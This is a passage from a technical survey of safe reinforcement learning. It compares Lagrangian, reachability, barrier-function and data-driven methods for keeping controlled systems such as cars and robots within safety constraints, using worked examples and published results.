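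Let η = 0.1 and start with λ = 0. At first the car never brakes and always crashes, so λ rises. From distance d, braking gives a higher penalized return than not braking once λ exceeds 500/d. The car therefore learns to brake from 15 m first, when λ passes 33.3, and then from shorter and shorter distances, reaching 7 m when λ passes 71.4. It now crashes only when it starts from 6 m, so the average cost is exactly 0.1, the constraint holds, and λ stops rising. Braking from 6 m would give a higher penalized return only if λ exceeded 83.3, so training converges to a policy that crashes every time it starts from there.

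A policy that crashes only from 12 m has the same average cost but earns less reward. So the constraint does not determine which states the policy keeps safe. That depends on the reward, and maximizing it favours giving up safety at the starts where staying safe would lose the most reward.

Discounting loosens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a single violation 230 steps into an episode has a discounted cost of 0.099. If η = 0.1, a policy could crash at that point in every episode, from every starting state, and still meet the limit.

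Setting η = 0 closes both gaps, since costs cannot be negative and a zero average requires zero cost from essentially every start. But if violations are unavoidable from even a small share of starts, no policy meets the limit. The multiplier also never falls, because J_c(π) − η is never negative, so penalties that built up under a bad early policy remain.

Ma, Guan and colleagues tested the average constraint on a braking car whose deceleration was limited to 5 m/s². They drew all training starts from the truly safe region, so failures could not have come from training on states where a violation was unavoidable. They then ran the trained policy from a grid of about 10,000 starts, and the region from which it stayed safe did not match the true one. In a robot navigation task, a standard Lagrangian method kept its average just under the limit, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded the limit.

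### A multiplier for every state

The state-wise version replaces the single limit with one constraint per starting state, F(x, π) ≤ 0. Here F is any function that is at most zero exactly when π keeps the constraint forever from x. The reachability value function V(x, π) qualifies, and Yu and colleagues use it in their reachability-constrained method. The discounted cost from x also qualifies if its limit is zero. Each constraint needs its own multiplier, so λ becomes a function λ(x), usually a neural network, and the Lagrangian becomes

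L(π, λ) = E[ J(x, π) − λ(x)F(x, π) ],

where J(x, π) is the expected return from x and the average runs over the starting states. If the algorithm could store every multiplier separately, the update would be λ(x) ← max{0, λ(x) + βF(x, π)}. A bad outcome from one start can then no longer hide behind good outcomes from others.

For the simplified car, F = 50/b − d is the distance by which the car overruns the front of the obstacle. For a start at distance d, the policy maximises −10b − λ(50/b − d), which gives b = √(5λ). The car then stops exactly at the obstacle when λ = 500/d². The multiplier settles at 5 for a start at 10 m, 10.2 for a start at 7 m, and 20 for a start at 5 m, the distance that marks the edge of the true safe set S.

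From 4 m, the car brakes fully once λ passes 20 but still overruns by 1 m. F then stays at +1, so every update adds β to λ, which grows without bound. The same happens at every doomed state, because F is positive there under every policy.

This divergence is partly useful, because as λ(x) grows, the reward matters less and less at x and the policy learns to make the violation as small as possible. But one network usually chooses the actions for all states, and an enormous multiplier at a doomed state can dominate its training. The designer cannot leave the doomed states out of training without knowing S in advance.

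Yu and colleagues therefore impose a cap, λ_max. They prove that as the cap goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of the original problem, in which the constraint applies only inside S. The proof assumes each problem has a unique solution. With a finite cap, the result depends on whether the cap exceeds the largest multiplier that any safe state needs, which is 20 for the car. With λ_max = 10, the car never brakes harder than 7.07 m/s², so it crashes from every start between 5 and 7.07 m, even though all of these are in S.

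### Reading a large multiplier as a warning

Ma, Guan and colleagues use the multiplier's divergence to detect states that no policy can make safe. In their scheme, a multiplier of zero marks the inside of the feasible region, a finite positive one marks its boundary, and an infinite one marks a state outside it. They argue that the multiplier gives information the cost estimate lacks. A high estimated cost may mean that no policy can make the state safe, or only that the current policy has not yet learned to handle it. In the second case, the multiplier should stop growing once the policy improves.

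The argument about infinite multipliers is sound if training runs long enough, but the interpretation of finite multipliers is not. In the car example, λ is positive at every safe start, including those far from the edge of S. The reward favors using all the available distance, so the constraint is tight for the car's policy even at 10 m, where full braking would leave 5 m to spare. A positive multiplier shows that the constraint limits the reward at that state.

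*Feasible Actor-Critic* also uses "feasible" in a weaker sense. A state is feasible if some policy can keep its discounted cost within a limit, which was 10 in the navigation tasks. A state for which no policy can do this certainly lies outside S, but a feasible state may still lead to violations in about a tenth of all steps.

In practice no multiplier reaches infinity, so the method needs a threshold. Ma, Guan and colleagues use the average size of the reward gradient divided by the average size of the cost gradient, because a finite multiplier has to balance these two gradients at a solution. This gave 2 in their navigation tasks. But the hardest safe states can require a multiplier far above this average. For car starts spread evenly between 5 and 15 m, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4.6 after training, which flags every start closer than 10.4 m even though the car can stop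 from all of them.

Several other effects weaken the reading:

- **Slow learning.** Growth is slowest just outside S, where the unavoidable violation is small. With β = 0.01, raising λ from 20 to 30 takes 1,000 updates for the car at 4 m and 10,000 for one at 4.9 m. The convergence proofs make this worse. As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, they require the multiplier to learn more slowly than the policy, and the policy more slowly than the value estimates, with step sizes that shrink over time. With steps of 1/k, a constant violation of 1 raises λ by only about 14 in a million updates.
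- **Memory.** The multiplier adds up violations from the whole of training, so it can still be high at a safe state where earlier policies failed.
- **The cap.** Every state that needs more than λ_max ends up at λ_max. With a cap of 10, the car at 6 m has the same multiplier as the car at 4 m, and it really does crash, because the cap keeps the policy from braking hard enough.
- **Smoothing by the network.** A gradient step changes the network's weights, not the multiplier at a single state. To first order, λ(x) changes by β times the average over sampled states y of F(y, π)∇λ(x)·∇λ(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Violations at y therefore raise the multiplier at any x that the network treats similarly.

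Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how smoothing can make the multiplier network penalise safe states next to a hazard. When the policy changes and visits different states, smoothing can also erase correct penalties at states that are still dangerous. The researchers mapped feasible actor-critic's multiplier around obstacles at several speeds and found that it was large almost everywhere at high speed.

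Their own multiplier separated the obstacles from their surroundings, and the penalised area around each obstacle grew with speed, as it should, because a faster robot needs more distance to brake. But inside the obstacles the multiplier fell as speed rose, because a fast robot leaves the obstacle sooner and collects less cost. Every state inside an obstacle already violates the constraint, so it is equally infeasible at any speed. Even a well-trained multiplier can therefore partly reflect how long a violation will last.

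The original evidence for the warning signal was thin. Ma, Guan and colleagues illustrated it with one episode from each of two tasks. In one, the multiplier rose above the threshold as a robot faced moving blocks. The robot waited, and the multiplier fell after the blocks moved away. If the robot hit nothing in the meantime, it had found a safe way out, so the flagged state was in S after all.

### A fixed penalty in the reward

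The simplest alternative is to subtract a fixed multiple of the violation from the reward and train as usual. This keeps the policy update of the Lagrangian method but drops the multiplier update. Any policy that maximises J − λJ_c has the highest reward among policies with the same or lower cost. Choosing λ therefore implicitly sets a cost limit, but the designer learns its value only after training.

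A fixed penalty can work for a whole set of states. Suppose the car loses 20 in reward for each metre of overrun and gains nothing for stopping early. It then stops exactly at the obstacle from every start in S, because no start requires a penalty larger than 20. With a penalty of 5, it crashes from every start closer than 10 m. The designer does not know this threshold in advance, and it depends on the units of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the correct λ by the same constant. If the car's rewards became ten times larger, a penalty of 20 would act like a penalty of 2, and the car would crash from every start closer than 15.8 m.

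According to Stooke and colleagues, setting the penalty multiplier λ very high to make sure the policy satisfies the constraint can cause excessive changes to the policy's parameters and destabilise learning. They divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to prevent this.

Experiments show the risk of setting a penalty too low. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 left high violation costs, while a learned multiplier gave the lowest violation rate of the models compared. Yu and colleagues' fixed-penalty baseline for a simulated quadrotor earned high returns but broke the altitude limits. Neither result rules out that a well-chosen constant could work. However, a constant gives no information about individual states, because it is the same at safe states and at those from which a violation is unavoidable.

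### Why the multiplier oscillates

A learned multiplier λ can make the cost oscillate around its limit, a problem that a constant multiplier does not have. Stooke and colleagues observe that the standard update is what control engineers call integral control, because λ is a running sum of past excess costs. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling, and it peaks when the cost reaches the limit. The policy therefore keeps becoming more cautious, and the cost drops below the limit. It stays there while λ slowly falls, until the penalty is too weak and violations return.

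The mathematics is that of an oscillator. Let θ be the policy's parameters, f = −J the quantity to minimise and g = J_c − η the excess cost. In continuous time, the two updates are θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg, where α sets the multiplier's learning speed. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, and A provides the damping. If A is small, the cost swings back and forth. Stooke and colleagues add to λ a term proportional to the current excess. This adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the damping but never reduce it.

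Their full rule is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max{0, K_P(J_c − η) + K_I·I + K_D·D}.

The integral term I is the running sum of the excess, kept at or above zero, and the derivative term D is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term reacts immediately, and the derivative term reacts to rising costs before they reach the limit. The integral term is still needed to remove a persistent violation. On a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200. A much faster integral term also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns fell.

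Later comparisons are less favourable to PID, which is worth trying but does not reliably reduce violations. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the benefit depends on the task. It also proposes another controller, which estimates the disturbances pushing the cost off course and gradually tightens the limit from the initial cost. With one algorithm on the CarPush task, the cost exceeded its limit in 54.9% of training with the ordinary update, 44.8% with PID and 29.1% with the new controller. With another algorithm on a racing-car task, the figures were 71.4%, 72.1% and 68.4%.

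### Penalising before the limit

Another remedy is to make the multiplier depend only on the current cost, so that there is no accumulated sum to unwind. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract a penalty that starts to rise before the cost reaches its limit. With g again the excess cost, the penalty is −(1/τ)log(−g) for g ≤ −1/τ², and beyond that point it continues as a straight line of slope τ. The penalty's slope acts as the multiplier. With τ = 10, the slope is 0.1 at g = −1, 1 at g = −0.1, and 10 from g = −0.01 upwards.

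A Lagrangian penalty with a positive multiplier λ penalises cost on both sides of the limit, so Yang, Wang and colleagues' description of it as zero inside the limit holds only when λ is zero. Unlike this penalty, the barrier they contrast it with has a slope that responds immediately to changes in cost, but its solution is slightly off the optimum, by at most 1/τ per constraint plus a term for the method's exploration bonus.

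The experiments compared the method with TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a single learned multiplier, on four simulated walking robots with speed limits. The table gives the average cost per episode over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Cost limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259.8 ± 40.1 | 239.5 ± 3.3 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 295.8 ± 61.1 | 313.3 ± 18.0 |
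| Ant | 465 | 466.6 ± 109.8 | 448.5 ± 8.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515.3 ± 294.2 | 431.8 ± 15.9 |

On all four robots, the preemptive penalty kept the whole interval below the limit and achieved a higher average return. The narrower intervals are the clearest gain, although the exploration bonus may account for part of it. This barrier acts on the policy's average cost, not on the state, so it is not a control barrier function despite its name. It protects no particular set of states, and the car that always crashes from 6 m would also satisfy it.

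### Stabilising a multiplier network

Oscillation is worse when the multiplier is a network, because each overshoot spreads to neighbouring states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on the violation to the policy's objective. The penalty reacts immediately and damps the oscillation much as the proportional term does. For the multiplier update, they compute a target value at each sampled state, max{0, λ(x) + ρF(x, π)}, where ρ is the weight of the quadratic penalty, and train the network to match these targets. This also corrects the multiplier at sampled states where a plain gradient step would have disturbed it.

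Across eight simulated robot tasks, the method combined safety and reward better than the baselines, with less oscillation. Replacing the regression step with plain gradient steps for the multiplier, while keeping the quadratic penalty, made the oscillations larger, so the regression step helps reduce them.

Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is rarely true of neural network policies. In the experiments, they relaxed the limit on the discounted cost from 0 to 0.1 to avoid excessive caution. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state meets this limit if the policy's only violation from there comes 230 steps later, even though the policy does not keep that state safe.

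## Learning the safe set together with the policy

Lagrangian training with one multiplier per state needs a constraint value F(x, π) at every state, and that value changes whenever the policy does. A hand-written barrier function stays fixed, but it protects only the set its formula describes. Other methods use sampled transitions to estimate which states a policy keeps safe, and most then use the estimate to improve the policy. Some try to estimate the true safe set S, some the safe set of a single policy, and one the part of S that a fixed dataset supports.

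### Learning the worst future value from single transitions

A learner usually works with single transitions from x to x′, not with whole trajectories. Yu and colleagues therefore learn the reachability value from its one-step equation

V(x, π) = max{h(x), V(x′, π)},

which they call the self-consistency condition. It holds for every policy. Jaime Fisac and colleagues had used the version for the best policy in 2019, with a minimum over actions. A learner that follows only that version gets a policy that always takes the safest action, such as a car that brakes fully even when the obstacle is far away. The condition for a given policy lets the learner evaluate a policy that also pursues reward.

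A learner can start from V = h and repeatedly replace the value at every state by the right-hand side, much like the earlier shrinking sequence of sets. But a network starts from arbitrary values, and the update may never correct a bad start. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large enough constant also solves the equation. Suppose the first guess is 10 everywhere. A car standing still 5 m from the obstacle has a true value of −5, but max{−5, 10} is 10, so the update leaves the guess unchanged.

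These wrong solutions are conservative. A function W that satisfies the equation exactly is never below h and never rises along the trajectory. W(x) is therefore at least as large as every future h, so W(x) ≥ V(x, π). Every state that W labels safe is thus safe under π, although W may label very few states safe, or none.

To get a unique solution, Yu and colleagues train towards a discounted target:

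(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′, π)}, with γ between 0 and 1.

If two guesses differ by at most e, their maxima with h(x) also differ by at most e, so the updated guesses differ by at most γe. The update is therefore a contraction, so it has exactly one solution and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. For the standing car with γ = 0.99, the guess of 10 drops to 9.85 in the first round and falls below zero in the 110th. However, discounting introduces a bias, because the discounted solution can lie below V and so classify doomed states as safe.

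### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues build this update into an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) evaluate them. Their safety critic Q_h(x, u) estimates the largest future h if the system takes action u now and follows π afterwards. Each training step makes four changes:

1. The reward critic Q(x, u) moves towards r + γQ(x′, π(x′)), where r is the reward.
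2. The safety critic moves towards (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), Q_h(x′, π(x′))}.
3. The actor changes π to lower −Q(x, π(x)) + λ(x)Q_h(x, π(x)).
4. The multiplier network raises λ(x) where Q_h(x, π(x)) is positive and lowers it where Q_h is negative.

As in the state-wise Lagrangian methods described earlier, the critics learn fastest and the multiplier slowest. A second version of the algorithm learns only from fresh episodes, and its safety target is the largest h in the rest of the recorded episode.

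In the underlying problem, the policy should maximise reward subject to V(x, π) ≤ 0 when it starts in S, and minimise the worst violation when it starts outside S, where violation is unavoidable. The algorithm doesn't know S, so it uses the capped multiplier from the previous section to approximate this division.

### When the policy recovers the whole true safe set

Yu and colleagues claim that their method can recover all of S if the starting states cover S. The proof is that any policy that satisfies the constraints has V(x, π) ≤ 0 at every starting state in S, so if those states make up all of S, the policy keeps all of S safe.

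The proposition concerns policies that satisfy every constraint, but it doesn't establish that training will find one. It also depends heavily on which states the training episodes start from. If no episode starts the car above 5 m/s, a policy that never brakes at higher speeds satisfies all the constraints. Even a wide range of starting states can miss part of S. In the simulated quadrotor task, the constraint limits only altitude, and training started at horizontal positions within 1.5 of the centre. A quadrotor hovering at a permitted altitude, at a horizontal distance of 1.8 from the centre, is in S but outside that range.

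A separate theorem covers training. It assumes that:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- some policy that the network can represent keeps every start in S safe;
- the networks are smooth in a precise sense;
- the learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite;
- the actor's rate becomes negligible relative to the critics', and the multiplier's relative to the actor's.

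Under these assumptions, training converges with probability one to what Yu and colleagues call a locally optimal policy.

Yu and colleagues admit that several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. It assumes finitely many states and actions, but theirs are continuous. Whether neural networks are smooth enough is an open question, so they clip gradients as a substitute. The learning rates can't sum to infinity in a finite training run, so they only keep the three rates in the right order. In the quadrotor runs, the critics' rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ and the actor's from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. The ratio of the critics' rate to the actor's shrank from 5 to 1, whereas the theorem requires it to grow without limit. Updating the actor only every fourth step preserved some separation. They also note that the method aims for safety after training and violates the constraint more often early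 on, because it explores the edge of the safe set.

The bigger problem may be that the proof leads only to a local saddle point of the Lagrangian with a bounded multiplier, where the policy can still violate the constraint inside S. For example, suppose a car can steer left into a dead end or right onto an open road. If the policy has learned to steer left and small changes of steering don't help, the multiplier λ rises to its cap and training stays there, although turning right was safe. λ is then the same as it would be at a state from which no policy can avoid a violation. So the theorem does not ensure that the trained policy stays safe from every state in S, even when the starting states cover S.

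### The double-integrator check

Yu and colleagues tested the claim on the double integrator, in which the controller chooses the acceleration a of a point moving along a line, with |a| ≤ 0.5. The constraint requires both position and velocity to stay between −5 and 5, so the constraint set is a square of area 100.

S follows from the braking distance. A point moving right at speed v needs v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² to stop, so its position must be at most 5 − v². Its position must also be at least −5. That leaves an interval of length 10 − v², which shrinks to nothing at v = √10 ≈ 3.16. Leftward motion is the mirror image, so the area of S is

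2 ∫₀^√10 (10 − v²) dv = (40/3)√10 ≈ 42.2.

S therefore fills about 42% of the constraint set. From the other 58%, the point obeys the constraint now but will inevitably break it.

Yu and colleagues computed S numerically and plotted the learned set over it. They describe the match as exact. Model predictive control with a barrier constraint gave a smaller set, while a version with a constraint on the final planned state gave one close to S, with some discretisation error.

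The test is meaningful because a method that learned only the constraint set would have been wrong over more than half the square. But the evidence is a plot without an error score. The two curved edges of S have a combined length of about 21.5, so an error strip 0.1 wide along both would cover about 5% of S but be hard to see in a plot 10 units across. The system also has only two state variables, so it is easy to cover the state space with starting states.

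### Feasible policy iteration

During Lagrangian training, the policy's safe set may shrink as well as grow. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm whose safe region, in theory, never shrinks. The algorithm extends policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

The algorithm can represent the region with the constraint decay function introduced earlier, F(x, π) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until π first violates the constraint. Like the discounted reachability update, its one-step equation is a contraction. Here, however, discounting does not move the boundary: F is zero exactly on S(π), whatever the value of γ. With finitely many states, a computer can even solve for F directly as

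F = (I − γCP)⁻¹c.

The vector c marks the states that violate the constraint, C is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 − c, and P records which state follows each state under π.

Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Compute the expected reward from every state under the current policy.
2. Compute F, which gives the current region S(π).
3. Outside the region, choose the action that leads to the lowest F. Inside it, choose the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the next state in the region.

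The region cannot shrink when the new policy π′ replaces the old policy π, because F(x, π′) ≤ F(x, π) at every state, so any state with F = 0 under π also has F = 0 under π′. To prove the inequality, suppose the system follows π′ for one step and π afterwards. F is then no higher at any state than if the system had followed π throughout, because outside the region the new action minimises F, and inside it the next state still has F = 0. The same comparison holds for a second step of π′, a third, and so on, which gives the inequality. Yang and colleagues also prove that the distance from F to its best possible value shrinks by at least the factor γ per iteration, so the region converges to S.

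In the car example, this can take a single iteration. Suppose the first policy never brakes, so its region has zero area. Slowing down postpones the crash, so step 3 chooses full braking at every moving state, provided that it settles ties in favour of harder braking. The second policy already keeps all of S safe. Later iterations can make the braking more efficient while keeping the car in S.

The proof requires exact updates on a finite set of states, but the neural version only approximates them. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues treat a state as safe if F is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the first violation is then at least 230 steps away. The slow car from the earlier example, 10 m away at 0.1 m/s, passes this test even if it never brakes. The mistake is harmless here because F rises above 0.1 when the car is about 2.3 m away, and training then makes it brake.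 In general, the threshold is sound only if a system that can avoid violations for about 230 steps can avoid them forever.

Inside the learned region, the actor's loss includes a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as F approaches 0.1. Yang and colleagues argue that this penalty preserves the region's growth. The penalty discourages the policy from leaving the region, but a gradient step on a shared network can still change actions at states outside the current batch, so the guarantee does not carry over.

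The algorithm was tested on four grid worlds, four classic control tasks and four robot navigation tasks. For the control tasks, the trained policies were run from a grid of starting states in S. The table gives the percentage of these episodes with a violation, averaged over three training runs. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) imposes the cost limit on every policy update. SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

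| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| SAC with a hand-written barrier | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method without violations on all four tasks, and its returns were close to those of a near-optimal planner except in lane keeping. Its learned regions grew during training and approached S. However, the percentages are consistent with test grids of only 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, and grids that coarse could easily miss a narrow band of failures near the edge of S. On the navigation tasks, violations were near zero but not zero.

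### A policy's value function as a barrier

So and colleagues use a policy's value function to build a control barrier function. As shown earlier, the best policy's reachability value is a valid barrier function. They observe that the same argument works for V(x, π) under any policy π, because V never rises while the system follows π. The level set of V is S(π), and a filter that enforces the inequality keeps the system inside S(π) no matter which policy proposes the actions.

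This makes a valid barrier much easier to find under bounded actions. For a double integrator that must keep its position p at or above zero, So and colleagues show that the standard hand-made candidate −v − αp is valid only for α = 0, where it forbids any motion towards the boundary. The policy-value method gives a larger set for any policy that can stop the system in time.

The policy limits how large the certified set can be. If the car's policy brakes at 5 m/s², V = −d + v²/10 and the level set covers 80% of S. To enlarge the set, So and colleagues repeat the procedure: they treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its value function and build a new filter. For example, suppose the car is 7 m away at 10 m/s, where V = 3. A controller that brakes fully whenever V is positive reaches V = 0 at 4 m and 6.3 m/s, and from there the original policy can finish the stop. One round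 with that controller would extend the car's set to all of S.

So and colleagues prove that the set does not shrink, but not that repetition leads to S. In their double-integrator test, two rounds nearly covered the true set. With two quadcopters that had to avoid a moving obstacle while staying within communication range, two rounds reduced the unsafe fraction of sampled starts to near zero, about 90% below the next best method. Their safe regions were also larger than the baselines' for a simulated F-16 jet with 16 state variables.

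To train the network, they record the starting state of a trajectory segment, the largest h within the segment and the state at its end. They discount at first to rule out the constant solutions, then gradually remove the discounting because a discounted value function no longer satisfies the barrier condition. They stress that a learned function does not guarantee safety until someone verifies it.

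### State-action barriers

The filter of So and colleagues needs an accurate model of the dynamics, because the barrier inequality depends on where each action would lead. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid this by learning a function Q_B(x, u) of the state and the action together. An action is acceptable if Q_B(x, u) ≤ 0. The definition has three conditions for a non-empty protected set of states:

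- Every state in the set obeys the constraint.
- Every state in the set has at least one acceptable action.
- Every acceptable action at a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

The best possible Q_B(x, u) is the larger of h(x) and the reachability value of the next state. When the simulated car is 6.4 m away and moving at 10 m/s, coasting and full braking both bring it to 5.4 m, because braking affects the distance one step late. After coasting, the car needs 5.5 m to stop, so Q_B = 0.1 and the action is unacceptable. After full braking, it needs only 4.5 m, so Q_B = −0.9. Once the network has learned these values, the controller can compare actions without predicting the next state.

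He and colleagues first learn Q_B by reinforcement learning, from the equation

Q_B(x, u) = max{h(x), min over u′ of Q_B(x′, u′)}.

This equation has many solutions, like the undiscounted equation for a single policy. He et al. prove that any solution that is at most zero somewhere is a valid state-action barrier, and that the smallest solution protects all of S. They add the average of Q_B to the training loss to push the network towards the smallest solution.

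The extra term can cause Q_B to label some unsafe actions acceptable. At an exact solution, the squared error has zero slope, but the extra term still pushes Q_B down, so the minimum of the combined loss can lie below the exact solution. He and colleagues give no formal guarantee for this version because its learning error has no bound.

The second version does have a guarantee, but it needs an expert controller that already keeps some set of states safe. The training constraints confine the protected set to those states. Let ε bound the errors in the two learned inequalities, and let β, between 0 and 1, set how strictly the barrier must fall along the expert's trajectories. The system stays safe if the designer tightens the constraint by 2ε/(1 − β) and accepts actions with Q_B up to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β). If ε is 5 cm and β is 0.5, the margins are 20 cm and 15 cm. If β is 0.9, they grow to 1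 m and 95 cm. The reinforcement learning version corresponds to β = 1, where both margins would be infinite.

A third version starts from a known barrier function and learns only its state-action form. It has a similar guarantee and suits systems where the designer has a barrier function but no model.

### Random transitions and returning to safety

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning assumes that each action has a single outcome. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to random transitions with a method called RESPO. They learn the probability φ(x, π) that π ever violates the constraint from x, which satisfies

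φ(x, π) = max{c(x), E[φ(x′, π)]},

with c(x) marking violations as before. The policy's safe set is where φ = 0. In a noisy system that set may be tiny or empty, while φ still separates a low-risk state from one with an even chance of violation. The recursion alone does not determine φ, however, because the constant 1 also satisfies it.

Ganai and colleagues also object to how Yu and colleagues treat states outside S. Minimising the worst violation does not reward a policy for reducing violations at any other moment. Suppose a robot is 0.3 m inside a hazard zone that it can drive through. It could leave within three steps, or move to a depth of 0.2 m and stay there forever. The worst violation is 0.3 m either way, so both plans score the same.

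RESPO minimises the discounted sum of violations instead. With γ = 0.99, the sum is about 0.6 for leaving and 20.1 for staying. For deterministic systems, Ganai and colleagues prove that if a return to the safe set is possible in finite time, the optimal policy returns with the smallest discounted sum of violations, provided γ is close enough to 1. Inside the safe set, the policy maximises reward subject to a violation sum of zero. The objective weights these two goals by the probability that the safest policy violates the constraint. Like Yu and colleagues, Ganai and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum.

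The objection matters for systems that can recover from a violation, such as a robot that strays into a forbidden zone. A car cannot recover from a crash, so limiting the worst violation may be the better goal in that case.

### Learning the set from recorded data

All of these methods can try actions, or at least choose which data to collect. Wang and Zhang consider a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded transitions. Their Monotone Viability Learning runs the shrinking sequence Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ) on those records. Each round has four steps:

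1. Label a recorded transition 1 if it involves no violation and ends in a state that the previous round retained, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the transition's starting state.
3. Convert the network's output to a probability, using trajectories that were not in the training data.
4. Retain the states whose probability is at least p_min, and discard the others permanently.

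The exact recursion retains a state if any action leads into the previous set. The data show only how often the recorded actions did so, so the method replaces the "any action" condition with a threshold on that frequency, p_min, which is 0.1 in the experiments. The training loss weights positive labels 199 times as heavily as negative ones. A state with a 10% success rate therefore gets a network output of about 0.957, which step 3 converts back to 10%.

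The labels are always 0 or 1, however many rounds have passed, whereas discounted values can become too small to classify reliably when the violation is far in the future.

Discarding a state by mistake is worse than retaining one by mistake, because later rounds can remove states but never restore them. Losing a state may also cause the states that lead to it to be discarded. In round k, Wang and Zhang therefore retain any recorded state followed by at least k violation-free transitions, whatever the network predicts. In their benchmark tests, removing this protection raised costs and lowered rewards.

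The containment theorem mentioned earlier also shows which states the data can recover. Let C be a set of states such that, from each one, the recorded behaviour stays in C without a violation with probability at least α. Suppose transitions are deterministic and the probability estimates are at most ε₋ too low and at most ε₊ too high. If ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋, every round retains all of C and nothing outside Kₖ. A state in C has a true probability of at least α, so its estimate is at least p_min. No action leads from a state outside Kₖ into the retained set, so that state's true probability is zero and its estimate is below p_min. Over infinitely many rounds, the learned set therefore contains C and lies inside S.

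Suppose the recorded drivers choose their braking uniformly between 0 and 10 m/s². If we ignore the time step, a car on the curve d = v²/18 must brake at 9 m/s² or more to stay on the safe side, and a tenth of the recorded actions do. With perfect estimates and p_min = 0.1, the method retains at least 97.8% of S. If the drivers never brake harder than 5 m/s², the guaranteed share falls to 75.6%, and the learned set cannot extend beyond d ≥ v²/10, which covers 80% of S, however much data they record.

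In practice, the recursion stops after finitely many rounds, when the share of retained test states has nearly stopped changing. After k rounds, the theorem guarantees only that the system can stay safe for k more steps. In a test with a simulated car, the recursion took 20 to 23 rounds to stop, and the learned set closely matched a numerical reference.

The theorem covers the learned set but not the policy that Wang and Zhang deploy. That policy imitates recorded trajectories with high reward and low cost, and a separate network scores the safety of each action it proposes. If the score is too low, the controller chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. That action does not have to meet the safety threshold, so the controller may leave the learned set even if the set is correct.

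### What each method converges to

The table assumes exact learning and leaves out the errors of neural networks.

| Method | Set in the limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability-constrained RL | S | Starts cover S, and training finds a policy that satisfies every constraint |
| Feasible policy iteration | S | Finitely many states and exact updates |
| Policy-value barrier, one round | Safe set of the evaluated policy | Undiscounted value function |
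| Policy-value barrier, repeated | At least the first policy's safe set | Same; no proof that it reaches S |
| State-action barrier from RL | S | Training finds the smallest solution |
| State-action barrier from an expert | Part of the expert's safe set | Small errors and β well below 1 |
| RESPO | States where the learned policy has zero violation probability | Only a local optimum |
| Monotone Viability Learning | At least the data-supported part of S, and nothing outside S | Small classifier errors and infinitely many rounds |

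Reachability-constrained RL and feasible policy iteration both evaluate the current policy, so their learned functions describe S(π) rather than S until training converges. The state-action barrier from RL takes a minimum over actions at every step, so its target is S from the start, whatever policy collects the data.

Because of this distinction, an "unsafe" label does not always mean that a crash is unavoidable. The car 7 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s can stop under full braking, so a method that had converged to S would label this state safe. An exact value function for the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² labels it unsafe. Monotone Viability Learning also labels it unsafe when trained on drivers who never brake harder than that, because no recorded action leads to lasting safety.

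## What a violation rate measures

Most published evidence about a trained policy is its violation rate in test episodes. This rate depends on the true safe set S, the policy's safe set S(π) and the states where the episodes start. It does not depend on the learned safe set L, although researchers sometimes use violation rates to argue that one learned set is more accurate than another.

### Unavoidable and avoidable violations

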